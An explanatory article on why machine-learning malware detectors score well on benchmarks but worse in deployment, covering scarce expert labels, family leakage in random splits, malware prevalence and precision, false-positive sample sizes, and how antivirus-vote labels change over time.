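# Scarce labels and unequal classes in machine-learning malware detection, and why benchmark scores overstate performance in use

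## How learned malware detectors work and how they are scored

Malware is software designed to do harm, for example by encrypting a victim's files for ransom or giving an intruder remote control of a machine. Antivirus programs have long recognised it by signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious files. Signatures do little against a program nobody has examined yet, and attackers can easily alter a file's bytes to avoid a match, so security companies have added learned detectors. A learned detector is a statistical model fitted to a large collection of files labelled malicious or benign. It scores each new file by how closely the file resembles the malicious ones.

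Researchers have built such detectors for Windows programs, Android apps and PDF documents. In published tests, the detectors often classify more than 95% of files correctly, but they do much worse on the computers they are meant to protect. Much of the difference arises because correct verdicts on new files are expensive and arrive late, and because malware is usually a small share of the files a detector scans.

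### From a file to an alarm

Suppose a Windows program arrives as an email attachment. Researchers call the file a sample and identify it by its hash, a short fingerprint of its bytes. Before most models can score the sample, other software has to turn it into numbers called features.

Static features come from reading the file without running it. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 3.2 million files, describes each Windows program with 2,568 numbers. These cover the file's size and randomness, the frequency of each byte value, the header fields that tell Windows how to load the program, and 76 text patterns that hint at what it does. They also include the errors a standard parser reports, since many malicious files do not parse correctly. Drebin, a much-studied Android detector, uses yes/no features, such as whether an app requests a particular permission. The data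 in *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) had more than two million of these features, and the 10,000 most informative did about as well as the full set.

Behavioural features come from running the program and recording what it does, such as which files it opens and which processes it starts. Researchers mostly do this in a sandbox, a controlled machine with recording tools, but there is often no time for this when an antivirus product checks a program. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, point out that a behavioural model on a user's computer has to work from whatever the program is already doing there, by which time an infection may have begun. Attackers can defeat static analysis by disguising code, and some malware evades behavioural analysis by doing nothing suspicious when it detects a sandbox.

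The model then combines the features into one score. In Drebin the score is a weighted sum,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if the app has feature i and 0 if it does not, and training sets the weights w. Joyce and colleagues use gradient-boosted decision trees: 500 rounds of training, each adding a tree that corrects errors left by the earlier ones. In either case the product raises an alarm when the score reaches a decision threshold τ. A higher τ means fewer false alarms and fewer detections.

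Whoever sets τ can only estimate the false-alarm rate it will produce on new files. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) set τ so that 1% of a held-back group of harmless files would trigger an alarm. On harmless test files from the same collection, the rate was 1.45%, which is 45% more false alarms than planned (the model detected 93.47% of the malware). Vendors care about much smaller differences because they run their models on hundreds of millions of machines. *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?* (Patel, Lu and colleagues, 2023) notes that at this scale a change of 0.1% can produce an overwhelming number of false alarms.

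### Why a label needs an expert

Training adjusts the weights or trees until the scores agree with the labels, which mark each training sample as malicious or benign. Labels are easy to produce for many learning tasks; anyone who can read can say whether a film review is favourable. Labelling a compiled program is harder because it is machine code, often deliberately disguised, and the labeller has to reconstruct what it does.

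*Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a detailed analysis takes hours to weeks per file, compared with one to sixteen minutes for a radiologist to label a scan, and adds that skilled analysts may still disagree about the answer. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) gives around ten hours, citing 2013 work by Mohaisen and Alrawi. *MOTIF* (2021), which introduces a malware dataset with expert-derived labels, gives the same average for a previously unseen sample. At ten hours each, the files in EMBER2024 would take about 16,000 working years to label, and even if that estimate is ten times too high, they would take 1,600. Researchers therefore usually combine the verdicts of antivirus engines, using a service called VirusTotal that scans each file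 with about 70 of them.

AI agents are starting to change how much work it takes to analyze a file. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the binary challenges in SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering benchmark, on its first attempt, up from 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's *Project Ire* agent reverse-engineers a file and gives a verdict on whether it is malicious, with a chain of evidence. In early tests on public collections of Windows drivers, it flagged 83% of the malicious files, and 98% of the files it flagged were malicious.

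Speed is still a constraint, at least on older figures. Raff and colleagues describe a Cisco study in which agents spent 46 minutes on one fairly simple piece of malware. *Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026) reports that Kaspersky's systems found an average of 467,000 malicious files a day in 2024. At 46 minutes each, analyzing them all would take roughly 15,000 agents running around the clock, though newer agents are probably faster. Agents also still work under human review in practice. In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026) lets an agent plan the work and run the tools but leaves the analyst to verify the findings and take responsibility for the conclusions.

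### Counting detections and errors

Once a detector has a threshold, every test sample falls into one of four cells. Eljamal and Hendawi publish the full counts for MalwareFormer, a model that reads a program's raw bytes:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (17,211 samples) | 16,966 true positives (TP) | 245 false negatives (FN) |
| Goodware (13,022 samples) | 253 false positives (FP) | 12,769 true negatives (TN) |

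Goodware is the field's word for software that isn't malicious. The usual metrics are all ratios of these four counts:

- Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 29,735 / 30,233 = 98.35%.
- True positive rate (TPR), the share of malware that the detector catches: TP / (TP + FN) = 16,966 / 17,211 = 98.58%. Recall and detection rate are other names for it.
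- False positive rate (FPR), the share of goodware that sets off an alarm: FP / (FP + TN) = 253 / 13,022 = 1.94%.
- Precision, the share of alarms that are really malware: TP / (TP + FP) = 16,966 / 17,219 = 98.53%.
- F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR: 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR) = 98.55%.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector can't get a high F1 by catching all the malware while raising constant false alarms. Eljamal and Hendawi report a macro-F1 of 98.32%, the average of the F1 for malware and the F1 for goodware.

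TPR uses only the malware row of the table, and FPR uses only the goodware row, so adding more goodware of the same kind would leave both roughly unchanged. Precision uses one count from each row, so it depends on prevalence, the share of malware among the samples. Prevalence is 57% here, and the same detector would have lower precision if malware were rarer.

TPR and FPR both change with the threshold, so a TPR means little without the matching FPR. Many researchers therefore report TPR at a fixed FPR, typically 1%. Others report AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold. AUC equals the chance that a random malware sample scores higher than a random goodware sample. A detector can have an AUC close to 1 and still miss a fair amount of malware. The main EMBER2024 detector, for example, has an AUC above 0.99 and a TPR of 94.48% at 1% FPR, so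 it misses about one malicious file in eighteen at that setting.

### Families, drift and the random split

Malware authors usually modify and reissue existing programs. Analysts group samples that share code or origin into families, often under several competing names. Family sizes are very uneven. Joyce and colleagues identified 6,787 families in EMBER2024; the twelve largest make up 34% of the malicious files, while 3,124 families have five files or fewer. A detector trained on one variant of a family will often recognise the others.

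New malware families keep appearing and old ones change, partly because attackers adapt to evade current detection methods. Goodware also changes as developers adopt new compilers and operating systems. These changes are called concept drift when they make a trained detector less accurate.

Experimenters normally test a learned model without regard to the dates of the samples. They shuffle the samples, train on one part and test on the rest. In k-fold cross-validation, they divide the samples into k equal parts, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every part has served as the test. They then report the average result. Both procedures are sound if future samples will resemble past ones. With malware, however, they help the detector by putting relatives of the test samples in the training set, and it would not have this help against a new family. The original Drebin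 tests used random splits with about two thirds of the samples for training. Under such a split, the chance that a given test sample from a family of ten has no relative in the training set is about (1/3)⁹, or one in 20,000. When a new family first appears in use, none of its samples has a relative in the training set.

Patel and colleagues tested how much the relatives help. They trained a detector on each of 184 families in turn and measured how well it caught the other 183. They then used these results to build training and test sets with no family in common, at three levels of difficulty. A stronger detector of a common type, XGBoost, scored 99.64% accuracy on an ordinary split. Without shared families, it scored 99.08% on the easy sets, 90.80% on the medium ones and 72.80% on the hard ones. The hard sets were deliberately built from families that detectors generalise badly between, so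 72.80% isn't the typical accuracy on a new family. The easy sets show that some new families are similar enough to old ones that accuracy barely falls.

EMBER2024 provides a more natural test because its training files come from 52 weeks and its test files from the following twelve. For 75 families that appeared only in the later period, the area under the precision–recall curve (a summary of precision across thresholds) was 0.8992, compared with 0.997 for a similar detector on the whole test set. Joyce and colleagues interpret the lower score as worse detection of new families. They are probably right, but part of the drop must come from the class mix. Malware made up half of the full test set but under 1% of the new-family test, and precision falls as malware becomes rarer, even if the detector is no worse.

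Near-copies make a random split even easier. When Basciano and colleagues kept only one file for each distinct body of executable code, BODMAS, a well-known collection of 57,293 malware samples, shrank by 79.8%. Removing files with identical hashes leaves near-copies in place, because changing a single byte outside the code changes the hash. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of ten benchmarks that turn programs into images, found that leakage from training data affected up to 50.6% of a test set and that hash-based cleaning did not remove it.

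### Where a detector sits in a real product

A commercial product typically passes files through a series of detectors. Kaya and colleagues describe a chain that starts with blocklists and signatures, continues with static models and ends with behavioural models. Each stage handles only the files that earlier stages could not settle. Speed is one reason for this order, since a deployed system may have to process billions of items a day. Microsoft says its Defender antivirus uses small models that classify files on the user's device within milliseconds, larger cloud models that take seconds, and a sandbox for suspicious files. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) says the first, fastest layers catch "the vast majority" of malware.

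So the later stages receive unusually difficult files, and a score from a general collection is a poor guide to how they will perform. As a rough illustration, Microsoft's reverse-engineering agent had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.83 on public driver collections. On files that other automated tools had failed to classify, and that would normally have gone to human reverse engineers, its precision was 0.89 and its recall 0.26, according to ITPro's *Microsoft quietly launched an AI agent*. The two sets of files differ in other ways too, so difficulty may not explain the whole drop.

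Operational performance means the detections and false alarms a detector produces on the files that reach its stage, using only the labels and knowledge available when they arrive. A random split of a public collection doesn't measure this, because it can include relatives of the test malware in training, labels that nobody had yet when the test files appeared, and easy samples that a signature would have stopped.

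Some papers report high scores for malware detection yet describe the problem as unsolved. Kan and colleagues note that many studies report F1 scores as high as 0.99, but write that the issue "is not completely solved". Joyce and colleagues call malware detection "far from a solved problem" in the same paper that reports their 94.48% TPR. It is reasonable to discount such statements somewhat, since people who release a new benchmark or sell a new classifier have a reason to describe the problem as open. But Kaya and colleagues support this view with measurements. They found that behavioural detectors that catch about 95% of malware in sandbox tests caught roughly half at best on real users' computers.

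## What rare malware does to precision, accuracy and alarm counts

MalwareFormer reached 98.53% precision on a test set that was 57% malware. With the same TPR and FPR, its precision would be 34% on computers where 1% of the files are malicious, so about two alarms in three would be false. The detector would misclassify the same fraction of goodware, but goodware would make up 99% of the files instead of 43%.

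### Precision as a function of prevalence

Let π stand for prevalence, and suppose a detector scans N files. Of these, πN are malware, and the detector raises an alarm on TPR × πN of them. The other (1 − π)N are goodware, and it raises an alarm on FPR × (1 − π)N of those. N cancels in the ratio of correct alarms to all alarms:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

A detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, which is close to the main EMBER2024 result, would score as follows:

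| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of calling every file benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.0% | 96.9% | 97.00% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 91.3% | 93.1% | 98.60% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 49.0% | 64.6% | 98.96% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 15.9% | 99.00% | 99.9% |

If an organisation sees a million files a day and 1% are malicious, the detector catches 9,500 of the 10,000 malicious files, misses 500 and raises 9,900 false alarms. At 0.1% prevalence, it catches 950, misses 50 and raises 9,990 false alarms. Real detections fall tenfold, but false alarms hardly change because nearly all the files are goodware in both cases. If an analyst needs five minutes to dismiss a false alarm, 9,990 of them would fill the working day of about 100 analysts.

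The same relation is often easier to use when written as odds. Before an alarm, the odds that a file is malicious are π to 1 − π. An alarm multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR. Here the ratio is 95, so at 1% prevalence an alarm turns odds of 1 to 99 into 95 to 99, slightly worse than even. For most alarms to be right, the likelihood ratio must exceed the number of harmless files per malicious file.

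Weaker signals have much lower precision. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) examines warning signs of malware in copies of a computer's memory. One of them, a sign of code injection, appears in every malware record in a published sample but also in 53.4% of the benign ones. Its likelihood ratio is 1.87, so at 1% prevalence only one alarm in 54 would be correct. A network-connection flag has a ratio of 17.8 in the same sample, but its precision at the same prevalence would still be only 0.15.

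The formula follows from the definitions, but its practical use depends on whether rates measured in one place hold in another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports measurements from outside malware detection. One detector had a precision of 1.000 on a collection where all the items were positive and 0.910 on one where 82% were. On a third collection, where 10.5% were positive, its precision was 0.183, so the average of the first two precisions, 0.955, would have been a very poor estimate. The formula gave 0.177, though this test is slightly generous because the calculation used the TPR from the third collection, which nobody would have in advance.

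The number of false alarms in a given time also depends on how often a detector makes a decision. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026), which covers attacks that flood a network with traffic, calculates false alerts per second by multiplying FPR × (1 − π) by the number of decisions per second. One of its models has an F1 of 99.36% and an FPR of 0.61% on a test collection. At the testbed's rate of 340 traffic flows a second, that FPR produces about two false alerts a second when attacks are rare.

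Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more malware. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, say that the desired FPR in production is at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less. On a collection of 20 million files from the security company Sophos, their best type of model had a TPR of 0.80 at an FPR of 0.001%. With a million files a day and 0.1% prevalence, it would catch 800 malicious files, miss 200 and raise about ten false alarms, for a precision of 99%. The detector in the table catches 150 more malicious files but raises a thousand times as many false alarms. Many papers report the TPR at an FPR of 1%, which is too high for most vendors to use.

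### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Axelsson (2000) made this argument about systems that monitor computers for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

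Axelsson then imagines a small site with a few tens of workstations. It writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects about ten records, so the prevalence is 20 in a million, or 0.002%. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, an FPR of one in 100,000 would give a precision of only 66%. Lowering the TPR to 0.7 would reduce precision by eight points, to 58%. He also repeats the calculation, counting ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day. An FPR of one in 1,000, a hundred times higher than before, then produces 100 false alarms against at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%. Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector more than the ability to recognise attacks.

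The argument also depends on how people respond to false alarms, since 100 alarms a day is not many in itself. Axelsson assumed that a security officer would start to ignore the system once about half the alarms were false. He had no experiments from computer security, but research on operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that even 50% was optimistic. Security teams may tolerate more false alarms than he expected. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2020 report that incident response teams often deal with "false positive rates" above 50%, which presumably means the share of alarms that are false. The teams keep working under these conditions, though they name false alarms as the main problem with their tools.

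Axelsson compared his requirement with published results and found that several detectors had FPRs ten to a thousand times too high, while a few came close to meeting it. He cautioned that the intrusion counts were guesses, that his model treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect, and that the result depended on what counted as one event. He added that proving detectors could not meet the requirement would take as much work as proving that they could.

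The reassuring result of his calculation for files that raise no alarm means little, because almost all files are harmless anyway. In the million-file example at 0.1% prevalence, only 50 of the roughly 989,000 files that raise no alarm are malicious. A clean verdict is therefore right 99.995% of the time, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time.

### Accuracy, F1 and the two curves

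Accuracy is also misleading when malware is rare. At 1% prevalence, a program that calls every file benign is 99% accurate. A detector that catches 95% of the malware and wrongly flags 1% of benign files is 98.96% accurate, so it scores lower than the program that detects nothing. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (Brabec and Machlica, 2018) cites a review of 517 papers on data with unequal classes, 201 of which used accuracy. Brabec and Machlica also found several papers whose proposed method was less accurate than always choosing the larger class.

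A program that detects no malware has an F1 of zero, but F1 depends heavily on the test set. It rises with precision as malware becomes more common, from 15.9% at 0.1% prevalence to 96.9% at 50% in the table. A researcher could raise a detector's F1 just by deleting goodware from the test. When malware is the large majority, even a program that calls every file malicious gets a high F1, such as 94.7% at 90% malware.

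Changing the class ratio can also reverse the ranking of two detectors, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows by plotting F1 against prevalence. Suppose detector A has a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 2%, while detector B has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 0.1%. On a balanced test set, A has the higher F1, at 98.0% against 88.8%. At 1% prevalence, B has the higher F1, at 84.3% against 49.5%. Someone who chose between them on a balanced benchmark would pick the wrong one for a typical computer, and an author could deliberately choose the ratio that favoured a new method.

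A ROC curve doesn't depend on the class ratio, which makes it useful for comparing detectors across collections, but calculating precision from it also requires the prevalence. The area under the curve gives equal weight to every FPR, including those too high for practical use. Brabec and Machlica describe network monitoring, where attacks are often rarer than one in 1,000 and only FPRs up to 0.01% are of interest, so 99.99% of the area covers settings at which nobody would run the detector. In an example they draw, the curve with 5% more area overall is worse in the small range of FPRs that matters.

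A precision–recall curve plots precision against TPR as the threshold moves, so it shows what share of alarms are real. But each curve holds for only one prevalence. Brabec and colleagues draw two very different precision–recall curves from a single ROC curve, using class ratios of 1:10 and 1:100. They also show that the area under these curves can rank two classifiers differently at different prevalences. The ranking is certain to hold at every prevalence only if one detector's ROC curve lies above the other's throughout. Precision–recall curves also don't directly show what share of harmless files a product would block, which a software company would want to know if it were worried about its own programs.

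The simplest fix is to measure TPR and FPR on as many files as possible, then calculate precision for any prevalence. Brabec and colleagues recommend this over the common practice of deleting samples until the test set has a realistic ratio. They tested both methods on an image classifier that detected one kind of lizard, which made up 0.1% of a standard image collection. They made thirty smaller test sets, each time randomly deleting about nine tenths of the other images so that lizards made up 1%. The precision–recall curves from these sets varied widely around the curve calculated from the full collection. Brabec's earlier paper with Machlica had advised making the test set resemble the real distribution as closely as possible, and calculating precision from TPR and FPR as a fallback. The later advice seems better for measurement, because deleting goodware discards evidence about FPR.

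### How common malware is in different settings

These calculations require a value for π, and estimates range from under 0.1% to over 80%, depending on where and what people count.

Kan and colleagues collected four estimates of the share of Android apps that are malware: about 6% from one company's telemetry, about 8% from the AndRadar measurement study, 6–10% from Google's 2017 security report, and 16.3% from the AndroZoo collection in 2023. They used 10% for their own dataset, partly because processing more goodware would have taken too many resources, and they warn against treating this figure as a universal benchmark. AndroZoo gathers apps from many markets, so its share reflects the apps on offer more than the apps people install. Google's *Android ecosystem security* charts the share of devices with at least one harmful app from Google Play, on a scale that ends at 1%.

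Newer Android figures show the scale of the problem but not the prevalence of malware. Google says its Play Protect scanner identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play in 2025. The German technology site heise gives 13 million for 2024 and 5 million for 2023. The scanner checks over 350 billion apps a day, but that total must count the same apps many times, so dividing the number of malicious apps by it would not give the prevalence.

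*A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (Van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) directly compared one month of VirusTotal submissions in late 2021 with records from tens of millions of Windows computers that ran one vendor's antivirus. VirusTotal received 39.8 million files, and at least four engines flagged 14.8 million of them, or 37%. The computers reported 686.5 million files, and the antivirus raised alerts on 1.9 million, or 0.28%. Malware was therefore more than 100 times as common on VirusTotal, where researchers often get their samples, as on the machines they want to protect. The 0.28% figure, now five years old, includes only what the antivirus caught, so the true share was probably somewhat higher.

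The share of malware changes again if each appearance of a file counts separately. *Mind Your Own Business* (Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues, 2019) covers 82 million computers in 28,000 enterprises between 2015 and 2017. Symantec's reputation system gave low scores to 14.6 million of 326 million distinct files, or 4.5%. Those files accounted for 135 million of 375 billion reports, or 0.036%, because ordinary programs appear on many computers. The 4.5% figure roughly fits a cloud service that classifies each new hash once, while 0.036% is closer for a detector that rescans every file a computer opens. Both are rough estimates because a low score doesn't prove that a file is malicious. The researchers removed 729,000 of the low-scoring files as benign, and VirusTotal had no record of 73% of the ones they looked up.

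Files that appear on only one machine are harder to classify. Li, Roundy and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, found that 94% of the program files on 100 million computers were singletons, and that harmless singletons outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1. Much of this goodware is unique for ordinary reasons. For example, Microsoft's .NET framework compiles programs separately on each machine, and some products embed a licence key in their files. Their detector had a TPR of 92% and an FPR of 1.4%, which gives a precision of about 45% if the 80:1 ratio still holds after their earlier filters. Nguyen and colleagues quote 80:1 as the ratio for files on a network in general, but Li and colleagues measured it only for files that appear on one machine.

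Malware figures for enterprises often give the share of machines that encounter malware instead of the share of files that are malicious. Dambra, Bilge and Balzarotti (2022), in *A Comparison of Systemic and Systematic Risks of Malware Encounters*, found that 12.0% of enterprise machines and 9.8% of consumer machines encountered malware during 2018. These percentages cannot be used in the precision formula, because a machine may encounter thousands of harmless files for each malicious one.

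The evidence that most downloads are malware is weaker than it looks, although downloads are the usual example of a setting where malware is the majority. Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci, in *Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads*, examined 1.79 million files that customers of the security company Trend Micro downloaded and ran in 2014. They labelled 9.9% malicious and 2.3% benign, and could find no label for 83% even two years later. Malware made up 81% of the files with a firm label, but perhaps a much smaller share of all the files. The data also left out files that were already common and downloads from trusted sources such as Microsoft, most of which were presumably harmless.

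With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, the precision formula gives the following for these settings:

| Setting | Share malicious | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal submissions, 2021 | 37% | 98% |
| AndroZoo apps, 2023 | 16.3% | 95% |
| Android apps, older estimates | 6–10% | 86–91% |
| Distinct files in enterprises, 2015–2017 (low reputation) | 4.5% | 82% |
| Windows files on only one machine | 1.2% | 54% |
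| Distinct files on one vendor's customers' computers, 2021 | 0.28% | 21% |
| All file reports in enterprises, 2015–2017 (low reputation) | 0.036% | 3% |

### How many harmless files a test needs

FPR matters most when malware is rare, and it is also hard to measure, because a good detector raises few false alarms to count. Suppose a detector raises none at all on n benign files. If its true FPR is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the FPR is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

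(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A tester therefore needs about 30,000 benign files and no false alarms to show that an FPR is below 0.01%, and about 300,000 files to show that it is below 0.001%. MalwareFormer's test included 13,022 benign files, so even with no false alarms it could only have shown an FPR below 0.023%.

Estimating the false positive rate (FPR) takes more files than bounding it. In *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, Berlin and Saxe (2016) calculated how many files give a 95% chance that the estimate is within 50% of the true FPR. For the rates typical of products, between 0.001% and 0.1%, they recommend about a million benign files. Around 10,000 malicious files are enough for a good estimate of the true positive rate (TPR).

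Smaller tests tend to make a detector look better than it is. If the true FPR is 0.01%, a test on 5,000 benign files has a 61% chance of producing no false alarms, and the tester would then report an FPR of zero. Berlin and Saxe saw a similar effect with their own detector, whose ROC curve looked better at low FPRs on a smaller sample than on 1.3 million files.

An error in the estimated FPR causes an error in the estimated precision. Brabec and colleagues prove that the uncertainty in precision, at any prevalence, is at most the larger of the relative errors in TPR and FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, 10,000 benign files produce about ten false alarms, but chance could easily make it six or fifteen. If the FPR could be between 0.05% and 0.15%, its relative error is 50%, and the bound allows an error of 50 percentage points in precision.

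Testers can also mislead themselves by choosing the threshold on the test set. Nguyen and colleagues write that every earlier malware paper they knew of either did this or didn't explain its method. A researcher picks the FPR they want on the test ROC curve and reports the TPR at that point, which assumes they know the exact threshold that will produce that FPR on new files. When Nguyen and colleagues set thresholds on separate validation files instead, they found that the usual TPR estimates could be off by 35% or more in relative terms. A threshold set on held-back files can still miss its target. Basciano and colleagues aimed for an FPR of 1% and got 1.45%, which at 1% prevalence would lower the detector's precision from 49% to 39%.

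These sample sizes also assume that the benign files are drawn independently from the goodware a detector will scan. Files from a few clean Windows installations don't satisfy this assumption, and near-copies add very little information, so 30,000 files is a minimum.

### Correcting a score for a new prevalence

Many detectors give each file a score between 0 and 1, which people read as the probability that it is malicious. If the training set was half malware, the score is right only in a place where half the files are malicious. Bayes' theorem supplies a correction. The odds for a file are the prior odds multiplied by how much more common its features are in malware than in goodware. If only the prior odds change on deployment, then

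deployment odds = training odds × [π_d / (1 − π_d)] / [π_t / (1 − π_t)]

where π_t is the prevalence in training and π_d the prevalence in deployment. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. After balanced training and at 1% prevalence in deployment, the odds become 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8%. At 0.1% prevalence it is 0.9%. A file would need a score of 0.99 to have an even chance of being malware at 1% prevalence.

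The correction works only for scores that can be read as probabilities on the training mix. Drebin's weighted sum can't be, so someone would first have to calibrate it on held-back files. The correction doesn't change the order of the files or the ROC curve, so it doesn't separate malware from goodware any better. It does help whoever sets the threshold to know how likely a file with a given score is to be malware.

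An organisation that doesn't know its prevalence, π, could estimate it from the share of files that raise an alarm, a, using π = (a − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). But when malware is rare, a small error in the FPR can change the estimate greatly. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, an alarm share of 1.094% implies a prevalence of 0.1%. If the FPR were 1.09% instead, the same alarm share would imply a prevalence of almost zero.

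The precision formula and the score correction both assume that the distribution of files within malware and within goodware stays fixed. Brabec and colleagues make this assumption in their first equation, which allows prevalence to vary. Concept drift changes these distributions, which can lower TPR and raise FPR. If TPR fell from 95% to 70% and FPR rose from 1% to 2%, precision at 1% prevalence would be 26%, compared with 49% at the old rates. The score correction also fails if a feature that used to be typical of malware becomes common in goodware.

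Moving a detector to a different setting can have this effect even if no time passes. Van Liebergen and colleagues found that the mix of malware families on VirusTotal differed significantly from the mix on users' devices, so a detector might not keep its TPR between the two, and the 21% in the table above could be too high or too low. Berlin and Saxe suggest measuring the rates separately for categories such as business software and shareware, then weighting them to match a particular network. This accounts for a new mix of familiar categories, but not for kinds of files that were missing from the test. Measuring how the detector performs on those requires labeling new files.

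## Where labels come from, how late they arrive and how often they change

A new file's label can come from an analyst who examines its code, someone who reads a record of its behaviour, customers who report a problem, or existing antivirus engines. Most researchers use the engines because no other source covers millions of files at a price they can afford. But the engines' verdicts change from day to day and are least reliable for the newest malware.

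### What it costs to label a file

A full manual analysis is usually estimated to take about ten hours, far longer than a quick verdict based on a sandbox report. *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (Aonzo, Han and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which professional analysts often classified a sample in under 30 seconds.

They also ran their own test, an online game in which 38 experts and 72 novices judged the same 20 Windows programs, 11 malicious and nine harmless. Players began each round with a blank report, lost points for every part of it they opened, and had an hour to judge all 20. The experts took 29 minutes on average, or 87 seconds per file, and got 16.1 of the 20 right. The novices took 44 minutes and got 13.7 right. Nobody got all 20 right, and the five experts with at least ten years' experience made two or three mistakes each.

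More than 60% of the experts misclassified each of three files. One was malware that infects other files, one was a component of the video game Fallout 4, and one was a harmless shortcut tool that intercepts keystrokes, as password-stealing programs do. Experts may do better in routine work, since the study's game penalised them for reading the whole report. But every report contained enough evidence for the right answer, which analysts can't count on in practice.

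A typical antivirus company collects more than 350,000 suspicious programs a day, according to Aonzo and colleagues. If analysts work eight hours a day, it would need about 365 of them to label every program at 30 seconds each, or 1,060 at 87 seconds each. A large company could perhaps afford either number, but at the speed of the game about a fifth of the labels would be wrong.

A sandbox uses machine time instead of an analyst's time. If each run takes five minutes, 350,000 files would keep about 1,200 machines busy all day. The sandbox only records what the program did, so a person or another program still has to decide what it means. Customers' reports cost almost nothing and concern files that reached someone. But they come only after the file has arrived, and customers are unlikely to notice malware that hides well.

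Engine verdicts are much easier to get in bulk. Van Liebergen and colleagues found that VirusTotal was scanning about a million new files a day in late 2021.

### From seventy verdicts to one label

VirusTotal lists each engine's verdict on a file without deciding whether the file is malicious, and the engines often disagree. *An Analysis of Android Malware* covers 2.47 million malicious apps and finds no pair of engines that both flagged more than 52% of them. Researchers therefore need a rule for combining the verdicts. They usually set a vote threshold t and count a file as malicious if at least t engines flag it.

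Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 papers from 2008 to 2018 that used VirusTotal. Of these, 22 didn't clearly explain how they processed the engines' verdicts. Of the remaining 93 papers, 82 labelled a file as malware if the number of engines flagging it reached a threshold. Fifty of those set the threshold at one, so a single engine's false alarm was enough to mislabel a file. Two papers required 40 engines. Ten papers trusted only a hand-picked set of engines, but they picked different sets and gave no clear criterion. Of the 115 papers, 104 took a single snapshot of the verdicts and didn't check whether they changed.

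The choice of threshold and the date of the snapshot can both change a label. Suppose that two engines flag a new malicious program on the day it reaches VirusTotal, six flag it on day 30 and nine on day 90:

| | Day 1 (2 votes) | Day 30 (6 votes) | Day 90 (9 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1 | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| Threshold 4 | benign | malicious | malicious |
| Threshold 15 | benign | benign | benign |

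A researcher who used a threshold of 4 on day 1 would train a detector to treat this program as harmless. If the program were in the test set, a correct alarm would be counted as a false positive. With a threshold of 15, both errors would persist after three months. A threshold of 1 labels the program correctly from the start, but it would also mislabel any harmless program that one engine flagged by mistake.

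Many researchers use a stricter rule for goodware. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of about a million Android apps, counts an app as malicious if it has four or more votes and as benign only if it has none. Under this rule, the program above would be borderline on day 1, and the collectors would leave it out.

### A year of daily scans

Zhu and colleagues also made the most detailed public record of how verdicts change. They took 14,423 Windows programs that people first submitted to VirusTotal on August 31, 2018. About half were flagged by at least one engine that day. They had VirusTotal rescan every file daily until the end of September 2019 and analyzed the verdicts of 65 engines.

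The researchers counted 2.57 million flips, meaning changes in one engine's verdict on one file from one scan to the next. About 68% of these were part of hazards, their term for cases where an engine changed its verdict and changed it back the next day. An update to the engine coincided with 67% of all flips. In another 15%, an engine with the same version and update date gave a different verdict, which the researchers couldn't explain. A few engines changed their verdicts much more often than the others, and AegisLab alone produced 14% of all flips.

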